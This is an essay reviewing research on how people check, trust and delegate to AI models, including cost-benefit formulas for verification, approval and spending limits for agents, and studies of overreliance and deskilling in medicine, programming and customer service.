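| Safeguard | Measured result | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training in AI | Doctors with 20 hours of it scored 11.6 points lower when half of the advice was flawed | No comparison with untrained doctors |
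| General accuracy figure plus a signal for each case | Doctors scored 7.6 points higher | The two were tested together, on planted errors |
| Bonus plus feedback | People rejected 42% of wrong answers instead of 20% | The two were tested together, and accuracy without the assistant rose as well |
| Bonus, with a model that was usually wrong | Accuracy rose from 9% to 16% | It stayed below the 27% that people managed without the model |
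| No time limit | Regular users got 20% right with wrong advice, instead of 12% | People still followed most of the wrong advice |
| Answering first without the model | None in these studies | People who planned first let fewer errors through, but perhaps because they were careful anyway |

General warnings are the easiest safeguard to add and probably the weakest. A notice that the model "can make mistakes" appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. An overall accuracy figure has the same problem. If a doctor learns that ChatGPT is right 80% of the time, she knows that about one recommendation in five is wrong, but she would have to investigate all five to find it. The signal for each case could show her which one to investigate, so it seems more likely to have produced most of the benefit in the Lahore trial. This is a guess, since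 the trial didn't test the two separately.

For signals to work, the model or models behind them must be able to detect doubtful answers. Liu and colleagues note that models often express their uncertainty badly, and warn that explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. The form of the explanation seems to matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists made the best diagnoses when the model set out its reasoning step by step. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists. Steps may help because a radiologist can compare each one with the scan, whereas a list gives her little to disagree with.

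There is good reason to answer a question before seeing the model's answer. A lawyer who writes down "90 days" before opening the model's draft will notice when the draft gives 30. The method is weaker where people and the model tend to make the same mistake. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, someone who first thought that the ball cost 10 cents would have seen the faulty assistant give the same answer. Answering first also uses up much of the time the model saves. Liu and colleagues list extra effort and the rejection of good advice as the known drawbacks of safeguards that force people to think first. For a forty-page contract, a reasonable compromise is to have the lawyer find the few terms where a mistake would do serious harm, such as the notice period and the liability cap, and let the model summarise the rest.

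Bonuses and feedback produced the clearest change in behaviour, but they are hard to reproduce at work. Shaw and Nave could tell participants within seconds whether an answer was right. The manufacturer may not learn that his notice period was wrong until he tries to leave the contract. By then the lawyer has approved hundreds of other drafts without hearing of any mistake, and each one has given her a little more reason to trust the next.

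A firm can create the missing feedback by planting errors, as the experimenters did. Suppose it plants 20 in a year's drafts, changing a notice period in one and a payment date in another, and its lawyer catches 8. The firm then knows that she catches about 40% of errors of that kind, and she learns straight away which ones she missed. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before any draft leaves the office. The errors should also resemble the ones the model makes, because a lawyer who learns to spot errors made up by a colleague may still miss the model's.

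## When handing over a decision pays

A firm that plants errors in its drafts learns what share of them its lawyer catches. It still has to decide whether catching them is worth her time. The answer depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that an output contains a serious error when it reaches the person who might check it. In the earlier formula for uncaught errors, this is e × (1 − g).
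- L is the loss to the user if an error gets through.
- c is the cost of checking one output.
- d is the share of errors that the checker catches, which the earlier formula called h.

Checking an output prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

p × d × L > c.

### How a better model can let more errors through

Suppose the manufacturer has a language model write the installation sheet for each machine he sells. A wrong sheet costs him $2,000 in repairs. An engineer can check a sheet for $20 and catches 80% of the errors. Checking then pays when p is above 20 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 1.25%. (The figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates.)

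With a model that gets 1.5% of the sheets wrong, each check saves him $24 on average, so he pays for the checks, and 0.3% of the sheets reach customers with an error. He then switches to a model that gets only 1.0% wrong. A check would now save him $16, so he stops checking, and all of the errors reach customers, more than three times as many as before.

If the manufacturer bears the whole loss, he is right to stop checking. His average cost per sheet, including checks and errors, falls from $26 to $20, whereas it would have fallen only to $24 if he had kept checking.

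But suppose each wrong sheet also does $10,000 of damage in the customer's factory, and the manufacturer doesn't have to pay for it.

| Average per sheet | Old model, checked | New model, unchecked | New model, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Cost to the manufacturer | $26 | $20 | $24 |
| Loss to customers | $30 | $100 | $20 |
| Total | $56 | $120 | $44 |

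The manufacturer still prefers to stop checking, although the total cost more than doubles. Once customers' losses count, checking pays whenever p is above about 0.21%. At 1.0%, he skips a $20 check that would prevent $96 of harm. Making him liable for the damage would give him a reason to resume checking.

When the engineer stops checking, the rate of uncaught errors rises by a factor of 1/(1 − d), which is fivefold here. A new model makes up for this if it gets fewer than 0.3% of the sheets wrong, because fewer errors then reach customers than when he was checking the old model. If he stops checking after a smaller improvement, more errors reach customers than before.

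In practice, the manufacturer rarely knows p. He could keep checking one sheet in ten at random, at an average cost of $2 per sheet, to see whether the error rate has risen.

He must also decide whether to use a model at all. If writing a sheet by hand costs $150, a checked draft at $26 saves $124, even if his engineer never makes a mistake. The saving disappears when checking costs as much as doing the work, as with the earlier question about which county a farm is in.

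The formula is also little help with the strategic decisions that Jadad describes, where the firm sees the results only after it has committed its money. If nobody can detect an error beforehand, d is close to zero and a check isn't worth paying for. But that alone is not a reason to let the model decide. The firm should compare the model's likely errors with its own, though it may know little about either.

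### Approving without reading

A lawyer who approves a draft without opening the contract may have decided that checking the draft isn't worth the time. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how this gives whoever wrote the draft control over the decision.

In their theory, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each of them can investigate, which takes effort and reveals either everything about the projects or nothing. The superior learns everything with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

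If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how far their interests agree and is at most 1. She approves his proposal because it is better than nothing and she can't identify a better one. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, she can expect

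E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

She has formal authority throughout, but he has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't. Approving without reading is then her best choice, so it isn't necessarily laziness.

Reading a contract herself is worth (1 − αe)B to a lawyer, where B is the value of the best option, e is the chance that her subordinate finds a workable option, and α is the value of the subordinate's proposals as a share of B. If a language model replaces the subordinate and both e and α are 60%, reading the contract is worth 64% of B. If both rise to 90%, reading it is worth only 19% of B. A busy lawyer will therefore read less as the model improves, and the model's real authority will grow without any change in the firm's rules.

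Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two of the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. Their example is company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and then have time only to approve it. Language models can produce drafts much faster than people can read them, so both conditions seem likely to be common. In slides published as Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans applied the idea to machines whose overseers have too much to monitor and called the result "real machine authority".

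Aghion and Tirole's theory needs some adjustment for language models. A human subordinate may prefer a project because it helps his career, whereas a model's proposal may fall short because it is wrong or because the model lacks information about the firm. They also argue that a superior can gain by giving up her formal authority, because a subordinate whom she can't overrule works harder to find good projects. A model presumably doesn't need this incentive. Letting a model decide on its own still saves the superior's time, but the firm has one less reason to do it.

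Their theory also assumes that an unread proposal won't do serious harm. In a footnote, they consider a case where one plausible project would lose money. The superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her information that rules out the harmful project. This works only if she can verify that information easily. A lawyer can similarly reject any draft that doesn't quote the contract's key terms. Software can verify the quotations, so she keeps real authority over those terms without reading all forty pages.

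### When help makes people try less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this theory to a firm with an employee and an AI system. The AI identifies the firm's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee finds her own preferred option with probability e, which depends on her effort. The firm decides in advance which of them will make the final decision.

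A person working with an AI tries harder when she has the final say, because her work then always matters. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. Either way, she tries less as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues describe this as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

Suppose, in a numerical version of the model, that the best option is worth $100 to the firm and the employee's favourite is worth $80. She values the firm's best option half as much as her favourite. With the simplest effort cost in the paper, she finds her favourite with probability 1 − E if the AI decides and 1 − E/2 if she decides.

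| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Average value if the AI decides | Average value if the employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | $80 | $80 |
| 37.5% | $69 | $72 |
| 75% | $80 | $78 |
| 90% | $91 | $85 |

The mediocre AI makes the firm worse off than having no AI, even though its recommendations are free and always correct. The employee relies on it and does less of her own work, so nobody finds a good option when the AI doesn't. The firm gets more from her if she has the final say, but with the 90% AI, the firm does better to let the AI decide.

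Athey and colleagues therefore reach the odd conclusion that a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have. It might even choose one whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because she will then work harder to avoid them. Few managers would buy a worse AI to keep their staff alert. A firm could more sensibly withhold the AI's answer in some cases, or pay people for the errors they find. Athey drew a more practical lesson, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people".

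The theory may also be too favorable to language models. In its basic version, the AI either finds the best option or makes no recommendation, so the employee knows when she has to do the work. A model that guesses gives her an answer every time, so she is just as tempted to relax but gets no warning when she needs to do the work herself.

### Radiologists who had good advice

People who receive advice don't always try less or defer too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists examine chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimates of the probability of various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The team compared the radiologists' answers with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

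The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their average performance. The estimates helped when the AI's predictions were very confident and hurt performance when they were uncertain. The radiologists did benefit from the clinical history, which the AI didn't have.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its face value, while giving their own reading nearly full weight. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and suspects pneumonia. The AI then gives a middling probability, largely because of the same shadow. She takes this as fresh support and becomes more suspicious, although she has learned very little. In the experiment, middling AI estimates led radiologists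 to raise their own estimates on average in cases where they should have lowered them.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses this kind of double-counting mathematically. If the person and the AI have mostly different information, the AI always helps. If their information partly overlaps, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, but a sufficiently capable one still helps. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI tools to focus on information people aren't already using.

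The radiologists neglected good advice, whereas people in the earlier experiments readily accepted wrong answers from a chatbot. Differences between the studies may explain this. The radiologists had professional experience and had to form a view of each X-ray, while the chatbot's users faced puzzles designed to mislead them. The AI also gave the radiologists only a probability, without a fluent explanation. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to generative AI.

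They also work out who should read each X-ray if a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. A missed diagnosis usually costs far more than $100, so the higher share is probably more relevant to hospitals. Showing the radiologist the AI's estimate is seldom the best option, because it takes as much of her time as reading the X-ray alone and she doesn't use the estimate well.

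### Sending each case to a person or to the model

Many firms have a person review everything the model produces. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested dividing the cases between people and the AI instead. About 2,000 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. The researchers had adjusted its confidence scores so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated as 70% likely to be true were true.

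| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| The person decides after seeing the AI's score | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| The AI decides when confident, and the person decides the rest unaided | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI decides when confident, and the person decides the rest after seeing its score | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

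The AI counted as confident if it put the chance that a statement was true below about one in three or above about two in three. Letting the AI decide those cases and people decide the rest gave better results than having a person decide everything, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's score on the uncertain cases made almost no further difference.

People added little when the AI was confident because they trusted their own judgment too much and overruled the AI too often. In an earlier stage of the study, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as a toss-up. Agarwal and colleagues found that this loss of effort reduced accuracy only modestly.

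Some firms will want a person to make every decision. For them, a three-level signal worked as well as an exact percentage, which supports the Lahore team's decision to give its doctors coloured lights.

The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. On its own, it would get 86.4% right. If a person always decided after seeing its score, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These projections are based on how people responded to GPT-4o, and nobody has tested the new arrangement on people. The answer key also has mistakes. When the team examined 20 of Sol's supposed errors, it judged only 8 to be genuine.

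The participants were members of the public, and without help they did only slightly better than the 65% they would have scored by calling every statement true. A lawyer reading a notice period adds much more than they did. The study is still good evidence that requiring a human decision can lower accuracy when the model is better than the person, and that people's time is most useful on cases where the model is unsure.

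The checking formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the new model still gets 1.0% of the installation sheets wrong but flags 5% of the sheets as doubtful, and four-fifths of the errors are in the flagged sheets. Checking only those sheets costs the manufacturer an average of $1 per sheet produced and leaves undetected errors in 0.36% of all sheets. His total cost is about $8 per sheet, compared with $20 without checks and $24 if he checks every sheet. With the customers' losses included, the total is about $44 per sheet, the same as if he checked them all.

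This depends on the model's confidence being accurate. If a model is sure of its false statements, as Guo and Li predict for some facts, no one will check them. Firms also need to be able to tell the cases apart. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) point out that people choose whether to delegate by rough category because they can't see everything that makes one case different from another. The manufacturer might decide that the model handles "standard supply contracts" well without noticing that this one has an unusual notice period.

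### Checking as the scarce resource

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) identifies the cost of checking as the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. It argues that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and experience, so a growing share of work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms will use the output anyway when they keep the gains and other people bear the risk. The paper calls this "privately rational", and the manufacturer who stopped checking his installation sheets is a small example.

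When a model does the writing, checking becomes the bottleneck. Suppose an installation sheet takes 50 minutes to write and 10 minutes to check. If a model writes it instantly, the whole job takes 10 minutes instead of an hour. Any further time savings must come from the firm checking faster or checking less, and checking less is usually easier.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that the first AI products to succeed were those whose output was easy to check. People can judge a chat reply, a picture or a short piece of code within seconds, so checking took little effort compared with the benefit. Longer tasks are harder to judge. Catalini and colleagues propose monitoring tools that condense what an AI system did into signals an expert can use, and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause.

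The argument is theoretical, and its weakest part is the assumption that checking will keep taking a lot of work. Proof checkers and simple comparison software have already made some checks very easy. The assumption is more convincing for matters of judgment, such as whether a supplier will be reliable. Catalini and colleagues also warn against relying on AI to verify AI, because both may miss the same errors, though this matters less when the checker has evidence that the first model lacked.

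### Productivity and the cost of correction

AI assistance saves time. *The verification divide* cites randomised trials, published in *Management Science* in 2026, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers used it more and gained more. Catalini and colleagues describe an experiment by Ju and Aral in which AI assistance raised each worker's output by 50% and improved the quality of the text, but made the results more alike.

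A count of completed tasks reflects some of the time lost to poor output. If a developer spends an hour repairing the assistant's code before submitting it, she completes fewer tasks. But the count can miss the time other people later spend on errors. Polished writing makes this worse, because a colleague may build on a fluent report for hours before finding a mistake in it.

The 26% figure allows a rough calculation of how much correction would cancel the gain. If a task used to take an hour, it now takes about 48 minutes, which saves 12. The firm still benefits if its other staff spend fewer than 12 extra minutes per task, on average, dealing with errors. Suppose one task in 20 has a hidden flaw that takes a colleague two hours to sort out. That adds 6 minutes per task and cancels half of the gain. At one in 10, the gain disappears. (The shares of flawed tasks are invented.)

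Firms may not notice the lost time, because the person who saves time is often not the one who loses it. Catalini and colleagues cite the management scholar Ethan Mollick's description of employees who secretly use AI to produce more. Performance measures rarely record careful checking, so these employees look productive while their colleagues, like the manufacturer's customers, deal with the mistakes.

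On balance, the trials give good reason to expect gains in programming, where tests make errors relatively easy to find. The evidence is weaker for reports and contract reviews, where c is higher and errors can stay hidden for longer. A firm that wants to know its own net gain should record the time spent on corrections as well as the number of tasks completed.

### Agents that act before anyone reads

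So far, a person could check an output before anything happened, but an agent may act first. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement between people, called contingent delegation, in which a subordinate can start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later, at some loss. She will then reverse only the decisions that would do more harm than reversing them, and accept the rest.

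Suppose an agent orders parts for the manufacturer, a serious mistake costs him $2,000, and returning the parts costs r. If someone reads the log in time to return them, catching the mistake saves L − r, so reading it pays when

p × d × (L − r) > c.

If returns cost $300 and checking costs $20 with a detection rate of 80%, it pays to read the log when p is above 1.47%, somewhat higher than the 1.25% for checking beforehand. If the parts can't be returned, reading the log afterwards may still help the firm avoid the next mistake, but only a check before the order can prevent this one.

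Whether a person checks an agent's action first should therefore depend on whether it can be undone. An agent can safely draft an email, reserve a hotel room with free cancellation or edit a copy of a file, because someone can undo a mistake. Sending the email, paying a non-refundable deposit or deleting the only copy should wait for approval. The lawyers who filed a brief with six invented citations also took a step they could not fully undo, since the judge would still know about the citations if they withdrew it. Looking up the six cases beforehand would have taken little effort.

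Asking for approval is worthwhile only when enough is at stake. With an error rate of 1.5%, a $20 check that catches 80% of errors saves money on average only when the possible loss is above about $1,670. With an error rate of 1.0%, the threshold rises to $2,500. If the firm requires approval for every $40 order, its staff will spend more on checks than the checks save, and will probably start approving orders without reading them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that added friction, or delegating only some of an agent's steps, changes how much people rely on the agent.

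A spending limit instead reduces L. If the agent can't spend more than $500 on an order, checking an order is worthwhile only when p is above 5%, and the manufacturer can reasonably leave most small orders unchecked. But he also needs a daily limit, because an agent that misreads a stock level could place the same $500 order 20 times. Spending limits also don't prevent harm that requires no spending, such as sending a confidential price list to a competitor. To prevent that, the firm has to restrict which files the agent can open and whom it can contact.

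Firms also have to decide what an agent does when nobody is available to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend that systems fall back on a safe default when oversight fails. For example, if an approval hasn't arrived within a day, the purchasing agent could place the usual order or wait.

A firm can't use counts of past incidents to decide how strict to be. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as people used AI more widely. The reports cover AI systems of all kinds, and nobody knows how many uses went well or how many errors went unreported. A firm can use the database to identify kinds of harm to guard against, but it must estimate p from its own records.

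### What each safeguard changes

The table uses the earlier example of the installation sheets, with the model that gets 1.0% of them wrong. Without any safeguard, the manufacturer sends the sheets out unchecked, and 1.0% of them contain an error.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Does he check? | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate model, or a test that catches half of the errors | p falls to 0.5% | No | 0.5% |
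| A better-trained checker | d rises to 95% | No | 1.0% |
| Quoted sources that make checking quicker | c falls to $5 | Yes | 0.2% |
| A reliable signal that flags doubtful sheets | p becomes 16% for flagged sheets and 0.2% for the rest | Only flagged sheets | 0.36% |
| Liability for customers' losses | L rises to $12,000 for the manufacturer | Yes | 0.2% |
| A cap on the damage a wrong sheet can do | L falls to $500 | No | 1.0%, but each does less harm |

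Training the checker achieves nothing here, because it is still cheaper for the manufacturer not to use her. Making checking cheaper lowers his average cost from $20 to $9 per sheet and cuts his customers' losses by four-fifths, so he has a reason to adopt it even if he isn't liable for the damage. Liability protects the customers equally well, but at his expense.

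## How reliance can wear down skill

In the installation-sheet example, the engineer always catches 80% of the errors in the sheets she checks. That share may fall if she relies on the model for years. A fall to 40% would triple the number of errors that reach customers if the model's error rate stayed the same. To offset that fall, the model would have to make only a third as many errors.

In the supply contract example, her share could fall in three ways. After five years of approving the model's reviews, a lawyer may forget which clauses tend to hide a notice period. A trainee who has only ever edited the model's drafts may never learn that such clauses exist. Or the lawyer may still be able to spot the 90 days at once, but no longer be in the habit of opening the contract.

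The manufacturer suffers the same harm in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The lawyer who is out of the habit could recover in an afternoon if someone gave her a reason to. The lawyer who has forgotten needs practice, and the trainee needs a teacher who still knows the work.

### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine and doesn't involve language models. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. After installation, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared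 examinations done without the software in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after.

Before installation, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who attributed it partly to overreliance.

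This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall, but the team had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen by chance after an unusually good period.

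The result is harder to interpret because, on days with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they managed before they had it. They may have looked less carefully on those days too, or the patients or the workload may have changed. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors seem more likely to have lost a habit than a skill. Three months seems a short time to forget something practised for 27 years, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the software. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected help from AI.

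A Norwegian trial supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
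|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors were measured, they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people stop relying on the tool.

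The Norwegian result is also fairly weak evidence that the software doesn't wear down skill. The software didn't help the experienced doctors, who may have paid little attention to it, and people who ignore a tool would not be expected to lose skill because of it. The confidence interval for their change also includes a fall of about five points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the less experienced group gained well over a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

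The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's team describes. Detection without the software held up, and doctors who were already good at it improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. On this evidence, a temporary lapse in attention seems plausible, but a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is unproven.

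### Learning with the answer at hand

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when a model does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of the programmers had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Both groups could search the web and read the instructions, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

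The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The assistant group was not significantly faster either, because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is the skill a person most needs to catch a model's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people learn to debug by making errors and fixing them. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those who had it.

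How the programmers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers by six patterns of use.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
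| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own pattern. Someone who asks about concepts may already be a better or more curious programmer, so the table doesn't prove that asking such questions would have helped the others. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that effort helps only if it involves thinking.

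The experiment lasted about an hour, and Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn the Trio library. A programmer who needed it for her job might have studied the code more closely. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code with less human involvement to reduce learning further.

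In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a tutor designed to withhold the answer. Singh and Guan (2025), in *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI*, summarise research on AI tutoring in mathematics, which found that students did better while they had the AI, but that those who relied on it struggled more once they lost it. They add that learners often overestimate how much they have learned from AI because they mistake finding a task easy for understanding it.

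### Workers who seem to have learned from the model

The main contrary evidence comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies that agents could choose whether to use. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

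A customer support agent may work faster with the assistant without having learned anything from it. Outages help to separate learning from the assistant's help, because they remove the assistant without warning while customers keep writing in. If agents had become dependent on the assistant, they should have done worse during outages than before they had it. According to Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, the signs of learning persisted during outages.

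This conflicts with Shen and Tamkin less than it seems to. A support agent sees a suggested reply, judges whether it fits, sends it and finds out how the customer reacts. Over hundreds of conversations, that resembles studying worked examples with feedback. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution and moves on gets much less practice in judging it. The trainee lawyer is probably more like the programmer, because he seldom hears how a contract turned out.

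A randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, had less encouraging results for experts. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that a similar assistant helped agents respond faster but didn't reduce the share of customers who had to come back. Customer ratings rose most for agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest. The experiment didn't show whether agents learn or lose skill over longer periods.

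### When experts need fewer novices

Even if every worker learned well from a language model, skill could still decline from one generation to the next. Much of what an expert knows is tacit, meaning she can't fully write it down, so novices have to learn it by working beside her. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of what happens when machines take over the tasks that novices perform in exchange for this training.

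People in his model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert runs one project, which requires N units of routine work. Machines can do I of those units and novices do the rest, so each working expert employs N − I novices. A novice ends up exactly as skilled as the expert she worked for.

Suppose N is 2.7 and I is 1, the values Ide uses in his own illustration. Each working expert then employs 1.7 novices on average. Since there are only as many novices as experts, the most skilled 59% of experts employ all of them, and the other 41% employ nobody and pass nothing on. The next generation therefore learns only from the better experts, and the economy grows by a factor of

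(N − I)^θ

per period. The number θ measures how far the very best experts stand above the rest. With Ide's value of 0.5, growth is about 30% per period. (His discount rate suggests that a period is roughly ten years.)

Now machines learn to do another 0.5 of the routine work. Each expert needs only 1.2 novices, so the novices spread out over the top 83% of experts. All of them still have jobs, but more of them learn from mediocre mentors, and growth falls to about 10% per period. If machines are m/h times as productive as novices and take over an extra amount Δ of the work, output after t periods, relative to what it would have been, is

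(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1 − θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt).

The first term is the gain from using better machines. The second is the gain from experts who previously could not attract a novice and can now start working. Both gains arrive immediately. The third term is the loss from worse training, which compounds. The result below assumes that machines are twice as productive as novices.

| Periods after the change | Output relative to no change |
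|---|---|
| 0 | 168% |
| 1 | 141% |
| 2 | 119% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 84% |

Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, and banks won't lend against knowledge they can't verify or repossess. Novices can offer only their work in exchange, and Ide suggests that this is partly why junior bankers work 100-hour weeks. Automation makes that work less valuable, so the best experts replace novices without bearing the full loss to the next generation. If people care enough about future incomes, the economy as a whole can end up worse off.

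The prediction depends on experts having a fixed amount of work to supervise. If automation saves an expert enough time to run several projects, she may take on more novices, which speeds up growth. A technology that creates new tasks for novices also raises growth. So the theory describes a risk to watch for, but doesn't show that language models are slowing the spread of skill.

The evidence on hiring is suggestive. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. Another study found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other results are mixed. A Danish study, for example, found little effect on earnings. None of this work examines whom the displaced juniors learn from instead, which is what the theory is about.

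Ide's basic model also leaves out the possibility that novices learn from the AI itself, as the support agents seem to have done. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts described juniors no longer asking senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI answers. They still ask about business rules, project conventions and architecture. That may be a good use of a senior developer's time, since a model is least likely to have this information. But juniors who ask their senior colleagues fewer questions also have fewer chances to hear things they didn't know to ask about.

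### Calculators, satellite navigation and contracts

People have lost plenty of skills to machines without much harm. The calculator is the usual example. Besides the reasons Ibrahim and colleagues give for this, people can check a calculator's answers without the skill it replaced. Someone who has forgotten long multiplication can still see that 19 × 21 can't be 3,990, because 20 × 20 is only 400. Estimating is a separate and much easier skill, and it is enough to catch a mistyped number.

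Satellite navigation may weaken people's sense of direction, but a driver who takes a wrong turn usually notices from the road signs and loses a few minutes. The same weakness could be dangerous for a hiker whose phone runs out of power on a mountain. The harm from a weakened skill therefore depends on whether people notice the error in time and on what happens when the tool is unavailable.

The cost of unavailability is easy to estimate. Suppose a tool is available for a share a of the work. It pays, despite the lost skill, if

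a × (gain when it is on) > (1 − a) × (loss when it is off).

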